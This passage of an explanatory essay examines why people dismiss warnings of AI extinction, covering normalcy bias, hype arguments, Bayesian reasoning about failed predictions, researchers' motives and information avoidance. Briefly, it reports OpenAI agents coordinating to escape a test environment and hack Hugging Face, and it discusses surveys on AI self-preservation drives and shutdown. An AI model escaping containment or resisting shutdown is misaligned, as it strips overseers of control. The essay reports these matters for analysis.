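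None of this research measured belief that AI could kill everyone, and a household robot is very different from a superintelligence. Still, the studies don't support the idea that films have frightened the general public, or PauseAI's idea that films have made it complacent. Films are also a poor explanation for changes in opinion. Americans had known *The Terminator* for almost forty years when YouGov first asked them about extinction by AI in 2023, and the film can't explain why liberals became much more worried by 2026 while conservatives did not.

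### The claim that 80% of people carry on as normal

PauseAI attributes much of the disbelief to normalcy bias, the tendency to assume that life will go on as usual despite a serious threat. According to its page, about 80% of people show symptoms of this bias during disasters, and the same thing is happening with AI. If so, most people's first response to the warning would be a reflex that has little to do with their reasons.

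The figure's source makes it look less reliable. PauseAI quotes from Gizmodo's *The frozen calm of normalcy bias*, but Gizmodo puts the share at "about 70%" and cites no particular study for it. Gizmodo lists *Time* among its sources, and *Time* had published *How to Get Out Alive*, in which the journalist Amanda Ripley (2005) wrote that 10% to 15% of people in a disaster stay calm and act well, another 15% or fewer lose control, and the rest do very little. The rest make up at least 70%, which is probably how Gizmodo got its number.

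The 80% figure probably comes from the British psychologist John Leach. The Week's *The last word* describes his "Theory of 10-80-10", in which 10% of people handle a crisis rationally, 10% lose control and about 80% are stunned. Ripley also took her description of the majority, "stunned and bewildered", from Leach. Before either of them, the psychiatrist J. S. Tyhurst, who published *Individual Reactions to Community Disaster* in 1951, had estimated that most disaster victims are stunned and bewildered.

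Leach was describing people on a sinking ship or in a burning building, who may freeze because they can't think, whether or not they believe in the danger. Someone who hears a forecast about the next decade and carries on as before is in a very different position, so a count of stunned survivors can't show how many people would disbelieve a warning.

Research on disasters supports a different finding much better: people delay while they check with one another. According to Ripley, people who escaped from the World Trade Center in 2001 waited an average of six minutes before heading for the stairs, and about 1,000 of them shut down their computers first. At least 70% talked to somebody before leaving. One survivor, Elia Zedeño, felt the building lurch and wanted someone to shout that everything was fine. Instead, a colleague screamed at her to get out, and she later wondered what she would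 have done if nobody had said anything. Ripley also cites the sociologist Thomas Drabek, who found that most people ordered to evacuate consult four or more sources before deciding. Mawson (2005) reviewed the wider literature in *Understanding Mass Panic and Other Collective Responses to Threat and Disaster* and concluded that people typically respond to danger by seeking out familiar people and places, sometimes for so long that people die.

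Checking of this kind isn't always a bias. Many people in the second tower stayed because they were told to. That instruction was fatally wrong, but it might have been right in other skyscraper fires. Michael Lindell, who studies evacuations, told Ripley that disbelief is the most reasonable first reaction for someone who has never been through a disaster.

If the pattern carries over to AI, people who hear the warning will probably ask others what they think of it. Merchant and Siegler both described this in September 2026, when worried friends and relatives came to them with questions. The pattern gives no reason to expect four in five people to disbelieve the warning, and polls that month showed no such majority.

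### Hype, cults and conspiracies

A listener who can't laugh off the warning may instead decide that the people giving it want money or attention, or belong to a cult. This response has the form of interpretive denial. PauseAI attributes it to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. Most people believe that sensible people are in charge and that their children will grow old. The warning contradicts both beliefs, and a listener can remove the contradiction by deciding that big tech pays the scientists giving the warning.

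People hold unwelcome conclusions to a higher standard of evidence than welcome ones. Yudkowsky cites the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, who found that people ask whether the evidence compels them to accept a conclusion they dislike, but only whether it allows them to accept one they like. Yudkowsky also argues that anyone who accuses an opponent of a psychological error should first show that the opponent has the facts wrong, because the psychology doesn't matter if there is no factual mistake.

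There are good arguments for being suspicious of the industry. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that a warning can work as an advertisement whether or not the speaker intends it. He jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. Seymour made a similar argument in Jacobin, but Serazio doesn't accuse anyone of lying, and he grants that the risks can be real. Experts called for a pause in March 2023, and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment followed.

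Hamiel adds a competitive motive. If OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says his products could cause extinction and Anthropic's Dario Amodei keeps quiet, OpenAI appears to have the better models. Hamiel also finds it telling that the labs did not try to rebut Coxon.

Some of Serazio's own research fits this theory badly. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and reports themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, so the companies apparently prefer a cheerful message in their advertising. Investors might be more impressed by warnings of extinction. But those warnings are also risky for investors, since a frightened public may demand a pause in AI development.

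None of this refutes Serazio, because his version doesn't depend on bad faith. For the same reason, it isn't evidence for or against the danger being real. Fires are a real danger even though people who sell smoke alarms profit from talk of them.

PauseAI answers the charge of cultishness by saying that people who worry about AI have no single organisation, leader, ritual or dogma. That rebuts the label, but not the more serious complaint that they reinforce one another's beliefs. Hamiel thinks that believers live in bubbles where they hear more and more predictions of doom, and that those with a following become more extreme to keep it. He notes that Hubinger used to work at Yudkowsky's institute. If the people giving the warning learned it from one another, agreement among ten of them may not be much more convincing than the opinion of one.

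Ball considers the argument about probabilities a distraction. He thinks the AI industry has drawn on centuries of stories about intelligent machines, presented its engineers as geniuses whose work nobody else can understand, and persuaded people that technical progress is practically a law of nature. Once the public accepts this, the danger seems enormous, unstoppable and beyond the judgement of outsiders. Ball was dismayed that so few journalists asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from. His argument is a strong reason not to accept Hubinger's 10% merely because of where he works, but it doesn't show that 10% is too high.

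Hamiel comes closer to addressing the danger itself when he asks anyone who predicts extinction to explain how it would happen. He complains that the usual answer, that a superintelligence would "figure it out", describes magic. He cites a report by RAND, an American research institute. Its researchers could not show in any of their scenarios that AI would definitely threaten humanity with extinction, but they could not rule it out either. Hamiel thinks people take "could not rule it out" to mean a much higher probability than it does.

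People who give the warning often reply that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will do it. But the beginner can be sure because grandmasters have a long history of beating beginners, and there is no such history for superintelligence, so Hamiel's question is fair. A forecaster who can't say how something would happen should at least be able to say why the obvious obstacles wouldn't prevent it.

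Critics can also reject the forecast without any theory about the people making it, as Marcus did. President Trump's dismissals reach a far larger audience, and they may affect his supporters much as the laughter affected those in the briefing room.

### The record of failed predictions

The trainers at Oliver's gym argued that there is always a scare and the disaster never happens. PauseAI concedes that everyone who has predicted the end of the world so far has been wrong. We can estimate, at least roughly, how much that record should count against the latest warning.

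Suppose a listener knows of 198 predictions that humanity would end, all of which failed. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the estimated chance that the next one comes true is 1/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of failed predictions. Here that is 1 in 200, or 0.5%. The rule assumes that every prediction has the same unknown chance of coming true and that, before any are tested, all values of that chance are equally likely. The 0.5% estimate is close to the 0.38% chance of extinction by AI that Hilliard and colleagues cite from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

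Then insiders such as Coxon and Hubinger speak up. Their warnings should raise the listener's estimate only if such warnings are more likely in a world where AI is going to kill everyone than in a world where it isn't. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the warnings if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warnings if it isn't)

A chance of 1 in 200 means odds of 1 to 199. If the warnings are ten times as likely when the danger is real, the new odds are 10 to 199, a chance of about 4.8%. Other assumptions give very different answers:

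| Chance before the warnings | Warnings 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.015% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 200 | 0.7% | 4.8% | 33% |
| 3 in 100 | 4.4% | 24% | 76% |

Someone who agrees with Hamiel would use a likelihood ratio near 1.5. If warnings are good for business, or if the labs attract people who were already afraid, insiders would give much the same warnings even if AI were safe. Proof that Coxon is sincere would raise the ratio only a little. Someone who thinks insiders see evidence the public doesn't could use a ratio of ten.

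Two warnings that each multiply the odds by ten would together multiply them by a hundred, but only if the warnings were independent. Coxon and Hubinger worked at the same company and may have drawn on the same evidence and arguments. A listener who treated each of the hundreds of signatures on the 2023 statement as a separate tenfold update would reach near certainty from any starting point in the table, so that can't be the right way to count them. The listener also has to consider the insiders who aren't alarmed.

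The starting probability depends on which earlier predictions the AI warnings are grouped with. If they are grouped with religious prophecies, it should be 1 in 10,000 or less. PauseAI prefers to compare them with engineers' warnings, such as that of Roger Boisjoly, who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 because he expected its seals to fail. But Boisjoly is famous because he was right. Yudkowsky remarked that preventing the Challenger disaster would have meant acting on every warning that looked as serious at the time, and most of those are now forgotten. The 3% in the table comes from AI experts, as cited by Hilliard and colleagues. Many of those experts had presumably heard the warnings already, so anyone who starts from 3% counts some of the evidence twice.

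Nobody can ever have seen a prediction of total extinction come true, because nobody would be left to see it. Survivors would find that every such prediction had failed, whether their planet was safe or was dangerous and had been lucky. Some people conclude that this record of failure is worthless as evidence. Even if they are right, that doesn't make extinction likely. It only means that the listener can't use the 0.5% as a starting figure and has to get one from somewhere else, such as an argument about how AI works.

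Humanity's survival is probably some evidence that past dangers were small, even though no one would be left to observe extinction. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen and survives. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, but he has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose, because that would have made his survival much more likely. Philosophers dispute how far this reasoning goes.

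The survivor argument also applies only to predictions of complete extinction. Disasters that fall just short of extinction leave witnesses or traces. Yudkowsky mentions the eruption of Toba, about 75,000 years ago, which may have left only a few thousand people alive. If forecasts of doom had often been nearly right, recorded history should contain many such near misses. Many old predictions also rested on a sacred text or an alignment of planets, and people can recognize these as bad reasons without knowing whether the prediction came true.

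Some predictions failed because people acted on them. Programmers spent years fixing computers that would have misread the year 2000, and when little went wrong, many people concluded there had never been a problem. Listeners who call that warning a false alarm overlook the repairs it prompted.

Yudkowsky once forecast a 90% chance that AI would be developed between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 as the most likely year. By 2008 he thought this forecast was "complete gibberish" and couldn't say where he had got the numbers.

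## Denial or disagreement: the case of AI researchers

A gym trainer who dismisses warnings of AI catastrophe probably knows little about AI and has no career at stake. Many of the AI researchers who dismiss the same warnings know the technology better than almost anyone, so they may be right. But they have also spent years building it, which gives them a strong motive to decide that it isn't dangerous.

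Nearly everyone would like the warning to be false, so having a motive to disbelieve it isn't enough to put someone in denial. It is fair to call disbelief denial when someone has encountered the argument and would find it more convincing if less depended on the answer. A person who would disbelieve the warning even without the motive, but would change their mind given strong contrary evidence, disagrees with it. Researchers can have both good reasons and a motive, as one of the field's founders did.

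### Yoshua Bengio looks back

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, helped lay the foundations of deep learning, the method behind today's AI. PauseAI quotes an interview in which he asked why neither he nor Hinton had thought about the danger sooner. He answered that it hurts the ego to accept that decades of one's work might be very dangerous. "I think that I didn't want to think too much about it," he said, and he suspected the same of others.

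He gave a fuller account in 2023, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book on how people could lose control of AI. He understood the argument but did not take in what it meant for his own career, and he went on feeling good about his research while "somehow looking the other way". He told TIME that when he did take it in, it was like learning that he had been building a bomb.

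This sounds like denial, but Bengio also had reasons that were respectable in 2019. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory performed so poorly that it was hard to feel threatened by them. He also thought it would be difficult to design safety mechanisms for machines that nobody could yet describe.

Evidence then changed his mind. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language had impressed him, and GPT-4 seemed to reason even better. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He had probably been calm before because he had reasons to think the danger was far in the future, which made it easy not to look at it closely. If he had been calm only because he wanted to think well of himself, a better chatbot should have made him resist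 the warnings more, since it made the accusation against his work more serious.

Bengio was also describing his earlier thinking after he had changed his mind. People who change their minds need to explain why they were wrong for so long, and they may think of a lack of courage more readily than an argument that once seemed sound. His account is good evidence about what the change felt like, but weaker evidence about colleagues who haven't changed their views.

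His opinion has since moved the other way. By January 2026, his new research had made him more optimistic about AI safety "by a big margin" (Goldman, 2026). An unkind reader could suspect a motive for this change too, since the research is his own.

### What researchers would not say aloud

The computer scientist Jeff Clune said, in a remark PauseAI also quotes, that "it was almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried." A worried researcher might therefore have kept quiet without denying the risk or disagreeing about it, so public statements from those years probably make the field look more sceptical than it was.

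Silence can affect belief indirectly, though. In the essay *Facing ai extinction* (2023), an AI researcher recalls knowing the arguments about power-seeking AI before 2012 but assuming that other researchers must have good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, the researcher decided that the main reasons were "cultural and historical". AI had been through several cycles of hype and disappointment, which had made researchers wary of grand predictions. If many of them took their colleagues' calm as a sign that somebody had checked the arguments, they were in much the same position as the people in the smoky room.

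The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which warns of extinction, was partly an attempt to make it easier for experts to speak openly. Its introduction says that experts can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the list of signatories is meant to show how many share that concern. According to Fortune (2026), the claim that AI could cause extinction was long outside the range of career-safe political speech.

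By September 2026 voicing concern had clearly become less risky for a researcher's career, at least in the big companies. Hours before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, posted that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). When executives say such things under their own names, fear for one's career is a poor explanation of why a colleague still isn't worried.

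### How well cognitive dissonance holds up

The usual explanation for stories like Bengio's is cognitive dissonance. The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people relieve the discomfort of clashing beliefs by changing whichever belief is easiest to change. For an AI researcher, "I do good work" clashes with "my work may kill everyone". Quitting would remove the clash, but it is much harder than deciding that the danger is a fantasy.

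Festinger and James Carlsmith published the classic test in 1959. Students spent an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenters then paid some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next person that the tasks were enjoyable. An interviewer later asked the students to rate how enjoyable they had found the tasks, from −5 to +5. Students who had told no lie averaged −0.45, those paid $20 averaged −0.05, and those paid $1 averaged +1.35. *On the mathematics of the free-choice paradigm* (2018) gives the standard explanation, which is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, but students who lied for $1 needed another way to make sense of what they had done, and concluded that they had meant what they said.

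Festinger's explanation of this result implies that an academic on a modest salary has more need to believe that AI work is safe than a highly paid engineer, who can tell himself that he does dangerous work for the money. This runs against the common suspicion that high salaries lead people to disbelieve the warnings.

Bengio uses the term differently. He told TIME that humans are "very good at cognitive dissonance", meaning that they hold inconsistent views when it helps them to reach their goals or save face. In Festinger's theory, the discomfort of inconsistency drives people to change their beliefs, so if people can live comfortably with inconsistency, they have little need to change them.

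In 2024 David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues published a much larger test of induced compliance, in which people say or write something they don't believe. It involved 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries, and was modelled on a 1983 experiment that used essays instead of pegs. One group wrote an essay against their own opinion after the experimenters had stressed that they were free to refuse. A second group wrote the same kind of essay with little sense of choice, and a third chose to write on a neutral subject. The theory predicts the largest change of attitude in the first group, because people who were free to refuse can't tell themselves that they had to write the essay.

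The first two groups did not differ significantly, but both ended up closer to the position they had argued for than the people who wrote neutral essays. Arguing for a position seems to move people towards it, but this may be because they think up arguments for it, not because they feel discomfort at having freely chosen to argue against their own opinion.

Another type of dissonance experiment has a statistical flaw. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which people rate some consumer goods, choose one of two to take home, and then rate everything again. The rating of the chosen item tends to rise and that of the rejected one to fall. Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that this can happen even when nobody's attitude has changed. Suppose a woman's true liking is 6 for a mug and 5 for a lamp, but her ratings vary a little and she gives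 both 5.5 the first time. She will probably choose the mug, and her second ratings will on average be near 6 and 5. The experimenter would attribute the new gap to dissonance, although the woman preferred the mug all along.

*When Prophecy Fails*, Festinger's famous study of a doomsday group, says that believers became keener to win converts after the predicted flood failed to come. Thomas Kelly, who examined the researchers' papers, disputed this in 2025, arguing that the group had sought converts well before the date and mostly gave up the belief soon afterwards.

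Cognitive dissonance is a plausible idea with less experimental support than its fame suggests. Writing an essay in a laboratory is trivial compared with spending thirty years on research, so the failed replication can't rule out that dissonance affects scientists who have built their identity around AI. But these experiments don't show that it does. Motivated reasoning, in which people apply a lower standard of proof to conclusions they welcome, is better supported, and the motivational account of the sceptics depends only on that.

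### What AI experts know about the arguments

A simpler explanation is that many researchers have never studied the case for worry. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning, and 111 responded. About two thirds were academics. He asked how well they knew certain technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

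In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, though it is central to the argument for catastrophe. It is the idea that AI systems with very different aims would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. For scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, the figure was 58%. Field's abstract exaggerates the ignorance by saying that only 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence. In his results, 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or better.

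| Statement | Share who agreed | Average, academics | Average, industry | Average, safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
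| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |

The averages are on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that anyone could switch it off and that the risks were overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop drives of its own and wanted researchers to be concerned.

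The clusters were loose, however. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned and 43% thought the risks were overstated, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. Someone can sensibly hold both views if they think the danger is real but smaller than the warnings suggest, and it would be strange to call that denial.

The table also allows a rough test of the motivational account. If money caused the disbelief, people in industry should be much more dismissive than academics. They were slightly more inclined to call the risks overstated, but only about fourteen people in industry answered, so the gap could easily be chance. They were also less inclined than academics to think AGI too remote to worry about or to say that safety work wastes time. The averages for safety researchers rest on even fewer people, probably seven, since every average is an exact multiple of one-seventh.

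Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with its premises. Respondents who knew scalable oversight well were much less likely than the rest to think AI could always be turned off (15% against 41%). But the correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated had a magnitude of only 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. The influence may also run the other way, because people who are already worried read more about safety. Nor does knowing a field's terms show that its claims are true.

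Field also randomly gave each person one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a *WIRED* article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Field thinks people may have reacted defensively. But 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so each text had only about 22 readers, too few to detect anything but a large effect.

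Some readers explained why the texts left them unmoved. One complained of naive extrapolation from a graph, and said that by the same logic Moore's law would eventually give us transistors smaller than the laws of physics allow. Another found "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". These are objections to particular arguments, and they may well have been fair criticisms of a five-minute excerpt. The respondents answered before the models of 2026 existed, so their views on how far away AGI is may have changed considerably.

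### Where the arguments part

Even experts who have thought hard about AI catastrophe disagree about it. In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first released in 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for the exact points where the experts' arguments diverge. They used 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, whose guests include many AI scientists and executives. Language models broke down what the guests said about AI risk into chains of premises and labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic chains in pairs to find root disagreements, the ones that would remain if the two sides settled everything else.

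On existential risk, 40.1% of root disagreements were about causes, 25.7% were about forecasts, 19.0% were about current facts, and 11.1% were about values. Facts made up a larger share of the premises, at 38.6%.

The AI scientist Yann LeCun thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy thinks a superintelligence can't be controlled, but both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks many well-behaved AI systems could contain a bad one, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because the most complex software ever written would have to run without a single bug for a century or more. He adds that people can recover and learn from ordinary security failures, but not from extinction. To settle their disagreement,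 they would need to know how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

This looks much more like disagreement than denial, but the method favours that impression. It is designed to find coherent reasoning, and the language models filled in steps that guests left out. About three quarters of the conclusions needed at least one such addition. Koçak and colleagues also say that they analyse what people said, which may not be how those people came to their beliefs. A researcher who believes AI will be safe because he wants it to be would hardly say so on a podcast. He would offer a forecast, and wishful thinking can influence forecasts most easily because no facts can yet contradict them.

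Still, outsiders should be slow to diagnose denial when researchers give detailed arguments. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by AI researchers, argues that extinction by a rogue AI depends on dubious assumptions about how intelligence and technology develop, and that a superintelligence would run into many physical limits, which would give people chances to intervene. Some of its writers worked alongside Bengio in Montreal and came to a different conclusion from his, though they had similar knowledge and similar careers to protect.

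### Building what one fears

Other researchers accept that the danger is high but keep building AI. Hubinger, who puts the chance of AI killing everyone above one in ten, is the best-known example. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall contrasts him with Coxon, who shared his fear but quit. Thompson's first question in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (2026) is why people at the labs would build something they think could destroy the world.

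In the constitution it wrote for Claude, Anthropic calls its decision to develop AI a "calculated bet". The company argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

The argument is consistent. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 15% if the cautious company stops and 12% if it carries on. A 12% chance of killing everyone is appalling, but stopping would raise it to 15%. Whether the company should stop depends on how the two risks compare, however large both are.

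But nobody can observe either number. By carrying on, the company may push its rivals to hurry and draw more money into the industry, in which case the figures could be the other way round. An employee can therefore be honest with himself about the danger and still deceive himself about whether his presence reduces it, and believing that it does is what keeps him in his job.

Clune has also worked in both AI development and AI safety. *Jeff Clune CV* lists him as an adviser to Google DeepMind from 2023 to 2025 and then to LawZero, Bengio's non-profit for safer AI. In January 2026 he co-founded Recursive, a startup that is teaching AI to build itself. *Richard Socher's startup is teaching AI to build itself* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, dismisses the warnings as "very creative sci-fi scenarios" that people sometimes disguise as research, and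 gives capitalism as one reason he doesn't expect an apocalypse. Clune helped found the same company after speaking openly about how hard it was to admit being worried, so Socher's stake in it may not be enough to explain his dismissal.

### Why the cause of a belief doesn't settle its truth

Even if Socher's optimism came entirely from owning shares, AI might still be safe. Concluding that a belief is false because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dozing off and seeing a snake seize its own tail. Benzene does have a ring structure, even though a dream is a very poor reason to believe so.

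The origin of a belief matters when other people use the belief as evidence. A member of the public who can't follow the technical argument may reasonably think, "Most AI researchers aren't worried, so I needn't be." Whether this is a good inference depends on whether the researchers would be worried if the danger were real.

Suppose 80% of researchers would dismiss the danger if it were small, and perhaps only 20% would if it were large and they had no motive to dismiss it. A researcher would then be four times as likely to be sceptical if the danger were small (80 ÷ 20), so scepticism would be fairly strong evidence of safety. With careers and self-respect at stake, perhaps 60% would dismiss even a large danger. The ratio then falls to about 1.3 (80 ÷ 60), which makes scepticism nearly worthless as evidence of safety. It still wouldn't be evidence of danger unless researchers dismissed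 a large danger more often than a small one.

Showing that researchers are biased removes one reason to feel reassured about AI, but a campaigner still needs an argument about AI itself to show that there is reason for alarm.

### Explaining the worried

Critics explain away worry about AI in the same way. They often suggest status anxiety, arguing that people who have always been the cleverest in the room dread a cleverer machine and mistake their own loss of rank for the end of the world. PauseAI attributes scepticism to the same pride, saying that people value their unique intellectual abilities and so can't accept that a machine might surpass them. If wounded pride can produce both belief and disbelief, finding it in someone doesn't show whether that person is right.

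Another suggestion is that people worried about AI are attracted to apocalypse. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) finds that belief in a technological apocalypse has psychological effects remarkably similar to those of the old Christian movements that expected the Last Judgment, though it notes that those movements hoped for a permanent utopia, not destruction. The Social Science Research Council describes a typical prophecy as a period of suffering, then a moment when humanity's survival is at stake, then a rescue. Its examples of that moment include an approaching asteroid. Asteroids do hit planets, so a danger can fit the pattern of a prophecy and still be real.

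Group pressure is a more serious possibility, because it would weaken the evidence in the same way that career pressure does. Clune's remark also applies in reverse at an organisation devoted to AI safety, where a researcher who stopped worrying might lose friends and a job. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also paid for his survey. It would suit such a programme if people who know more about safety research worry more, but the problem with his conclusion is that the correlation is weak, regardless of who paid for the survey.

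One former believer, a mathematician who had considered a career in AI safety, privately looked for such causes and found three. Talk of machines that "learn" and "decide" had made them seem more like agents than they were. AI safety work also offered a chance to save the universe, the only thing a well-paid and respected job in computing couldn't offer. And because people usually state probabilities as ordinary percentages, it had felt absurd to put the chance of AI catastrophe at a number with thirty zeros after the decimal point, even if that was the right answer.

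This is unusually honest, and it gives that person a good reason to reconsider the question from the start. It doesn't justify the suggestion that followed, that AI safety work has less than a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of being effective. Discovering that a belief was held for bad reasons doesn't show that it is false, and a probability that small would need overwhelming evidence of its own.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil take a more useful approach to people who worry about AI catastrophe. They review the tacit assumptions behind the scenarios, such as the idea of an intelligence that seeks power, and these assumptions can be checked regardless of who holds them. Bengio asks people with strong positions on either side, himself included, to examine the emotions behind their certainty. This is good advice, but it is much harder to apply to someone else than to oneself.

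### How to tell denial from disagreement

Outsiders can observe how people handle arguments, though not their motives. The economist Bryan Caplan has proposed asking people to state an opponent's case so well that the opponent's allies would think one of them had written it. An AI researcher who could only describe evil robots from a film would fail this test. That would suggest ignorance more than denial, since people can't suppress an argument they have never encountered. A researcher who passed could still be in denial. Bengio understood Russell's book in 2019 but, by his own account, still ignored its warning.

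It is more revealing to ask what evidence would change someone's mind, and then see how they respond if it appears. That evidence has to be something that would happen before extinction, such as AI agents acting against instructions outside an experiment. Thompson describes a recent example, in which OpenAI agents coordinated to break out of their test environment and hack the website Hugging Face. A sceptic who had named this kind of event in advance should now be somewhat more worried, or have a good explanation. The security experts in Hall's article took such incidents seriously without expecting extinction, and called for tighter oversight instead of panic. A person may have good reasons to revise a test once, but someone who sets a harder test every time AI passes the last one is probably defending a conclusion they have already reached.

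People who worry about AI catastrophe have to meet the same standard. If they take an AI's misbehavior as proof of the danger and its good behavior as a sign that it is hiding its intentions, no observation could reassure them. Bengio met this standard better than most people on either side. He became alarmed in 2023 because of ChatGPT, and more hopeful three years later because of new research.

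The most direct sign of denial is a double standard for evidence, which psychologists can measure. In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez gave students a strip of paper that supposedly tested their saliva for an enzyme. The strip never changed colour. Students who believed this was bad news about their health took longer to accept the result, and were more likely to test themselves again, than students who believed it was good news. Both groups saw the same result, so the difference must have come from what they thought it meant for their health.

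The same comparison would work for AI. One respondent told Field that trends can't predict the future. An experimenter could ask him whether he extrapolates when he estimates how much computing power his next model will need. If a lab employee says that somebody worse would build superintelligence anyway, the experimenter could ask whether he would accept that defence from a virologist making a deadlier strain of flu. There may be good reasons to treat the cases differently, so the experimenter should also put them to people with the same training but no stake in AI. If those people judged both cases alike and the researchers did not, it would be fair to call the difference denial.

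## Accepting the risk and not thinking about it

Many people accept the warning but do nothing about it. In The Argument's poll, a quarter of American voters thought extinction by AI was likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues. Meindertsma's acquaintances told him he was right but didn't want to hear more. PauseAI says most people who learn of the danger end up "carrying on with their days as if they have learned nothing".

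PauseAI's explanations for this contradict each other. One is that people can't bear to think about their own deaths, so they shut the news out. Another is that people evolved to fear heights, loud noises and big animals with sharp teeth, and a superintelligence triggers none of these fears. But people who feel no fear have no reason to shut the news out. Each explanation may be true of some people, and the two groups look the same from outside. Most psychological theories of avoidance assume that people feel the fear.

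### When knowing costs more than it is worth

*Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviews a large body of research in which people refuse free, accurate information. Economists traditionally held that information is valuable only if it leads to better decisions, and on that view hardly anyone should refuse it. In one experiment, researchers offered people tests for two incurable herpes viruses. Five per cent gave up $10 to avoid learning their result for one virus, and 16% did so for the other, which is sexually transmitted and which most participants considered more serious.

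Golman and colleagues explain this by separating two effects of information. It can improve a decision, and it can also make a person feel better or worse whether or not there is a decision to make. A simple formula puts the two together:

value of learning = (chance that it changes what one does × gain if it does) − dread it causes

Dread here is net of any relief, since some people would find the information reassuring.

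Suppose a nurse is deciding whether to spend an evening reading about AI catastrophe. She expects some bad nights afterwards and would pay $100 to avoid them. She thinks there is a one in ten chance that the reading would lead her to do something, such as write to her senator, but that her letter would achieve nothing. For her, the evening is worth 0.1 × $0 − $100, or −$100. The senator's aide is drafting a bill on AI. He expects the same bad nights and the same one in ten chance of acting differently, but a better bill would be worth $5,000 to him. His evening is worth 0.1 × $5,000 − $100, or $400, so he reads.

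| Person | Chance that learning changes what they do | Gain if it does | Dread | Value of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse with no influence | 10% | $0 | $100 | −$100 |
| The same nurse, after a campaign offers her useful work | 30% | $500 | $100 | +$50 |
| Senator's aide | 10% | $5,000 | $100 | +$400 |
| A much more anxious aide | 10% | $5,000 | $600 | −$100 |

The probability of extinction affects the formula indirectly, through the gain and the dread. If the nurse comes to think extinction more likely, her dread grows while her gain stays at zero, so she has even more reason to look away. The aide's gain and dread both grow. A person without influence can therefore call extinction likely and refuse to think about it without being inconsistent.

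Medical research suggests that people are more willing to learn about a danger when they can do something about it. In one study that Golman and colleagues describe, 33% to 47% of people wanted a test for a genetic condition when there was no treatment, compared with 80% to 93% when there was one. In a survey, 39% said they would rather not know their chance of getting cancer, and people who thought little could be done to prevent it were more likely to say this.

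People avoid looking at bad news even when they already know it. Someone who knows that their bank account is empty may still not log in to see the balance. Investors log in repeatedly at weekends when the market has gone up, although the figures can't have changed since Friday, and do so less when it has gone down. Someone who already agrees with a warning about AI may avoid it in the same way, which is a little different from a patient skipping a test to avoid learning the result.

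People at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder, may be the closest parallel. Many never get tested. They know they are at risk, but they make the same kinds of major life decisions as people who have tested negative, and very different ones from people who have tested positive. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone but still pays into a pension may be doing something similar.

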